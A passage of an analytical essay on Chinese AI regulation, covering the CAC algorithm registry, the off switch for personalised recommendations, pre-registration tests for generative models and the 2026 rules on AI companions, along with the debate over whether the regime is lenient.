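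Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, expected the data requirements to do the most damage because Chinese developers would struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors if everything in them had to be accurate. The CAC softened that clause three months later, so her prediction was never tested. Triolo thought political control would be the hard part. Censors were used to blocking forbidden words, but a chatbot composes a new answer each time, and too many restrictions would make its answers dull. Creemers was less worried because he expected Chinese companies to build AI into cars, household appliances and public services, where awkward political questions rarely come up and there is plenty of government support.

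Ding also took part in this debate, publishing "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" with Toner and Jenny Xiao in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023. The legal scholar Angela Zhang cites the article in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* as one of the warnings that regulation could hold back Chinese innovation.

Zhang herself argues the opposite, that the interim measures give the public little protection and served mainly to signal to investors and officials that the government wanted the industry to grow. The state has good reasons to be lenient, since it funds AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. A weak economy and American limits on chip exports gave it further reasons. She thinks this leniency may help Chinese companies in the short term but could also let dangers build up until there is an accident.

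Her own evidence only partly supports the word "lenient." She calls the security assessment a licensing requirement that no other country had imposed. She also says that Chinese authorities had told Tencent and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and that Apple was later made to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. A government can restrict which chatbots the public may use while still wanting its AI industry to grow.

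### What enforcement looked like

The first registry filings seemed to support those who thought the rules were weak. In August 2022 the CAC published 30 of them, from companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022) found in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that most were a single page long and contained almost no information. Weibo's entry for its hot-search list gave an explanation anyone could have guessed: the algorithm adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Chen Bing had predicted that March that ordinary people would not understand the disclosures, and that there would be little reason to trust them without outside scrutiny.

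Companies had to submit more than what appeared on the public pages. Sheehan and Du examined the registry's user manual and found that the CAC also asks companies to list the names and sources of their training datasets, state whether the algorithm uses biometric data, and submit a security self-assessment. They saw no sign that the CAC gets the code, although some commentators had assumed it did. Micah Musser complained in *Don’t Assume China’s AI Regulations Are Just a Power Play* that much of the commentary on the 30 filings had described the goals of the rules in "maximalist terms".

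It is unclear whether the CAC could use the information. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to officials. Sheehan and Du still thought the regulator would learn from the registry what it didn't know and what to ask for next.

The off switch also had problems. Xiong Jie, an IT professional, tested it for the news site Guancha in an article translated in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. The big apps had added the switch by the time the provisions took effect, but Xiong had trouble finding it. On the question-and-answer site Zhihu, turning off personalisation left a page with no more than three new items a day. Xiong suspected that Zhihu was trying to get users to turn it back on, and suggested that apps should need permission before personalising anything. One person's test of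 one site cannot show how common this was, but it shows how a company can comply with Article 17 while making the off switch unattractive to use.

Generative AI companies faced much tighter control. Filing still formally meant submitting documents, but Sheehan found that regulators withheld their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which turned the registry into something close to a licensing system.

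In October 2023 a Chinese standards body drafted tests for models to pass before registration. Less than 4 percent of the content in each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive questions, including those about politics and ideology, had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many such questions a model could refuse, so a developer could not pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. These requirements are far more demanding than the interim measures appear to be, which counts against Zhang's description of the system as lenient. They do not refute her view that the public gets little protection, since a model could pass the political tests and still give bad medical advice.

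More than three years after the draft provisions, the older platforms were still under pressure to address the same two complaints. In January 2025, Caixin Global's *The Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform and Balance* (2025) reported that Meituan was changing its algorithms to benefit riders and that Douyin was working on transparency to counter information cocoons.

The State Council's legislative plan of June 2023 mentioned a general AI law, but in February 2024 Sheehan wrote that China was still debating whether to have one. Regulators kept writing rules for single applications. The latest rules cover AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, and took effect on 15 July 2026. According to the University of Cologne's *Love, Simulated*, the largest Chinese platforms shut down their personalised companion features almost overnight, and Alibaba's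 Qianwen ended its service at once. The fines are at most 200,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Alibaba. Creemers had likewise thought the 2021 draft's maximum fine of 30,000 yuan minimal for companies with billions in revenue. But the companion rules also allow regulators to suspend a service, which is a much more serious threat to a large platform than the fine.
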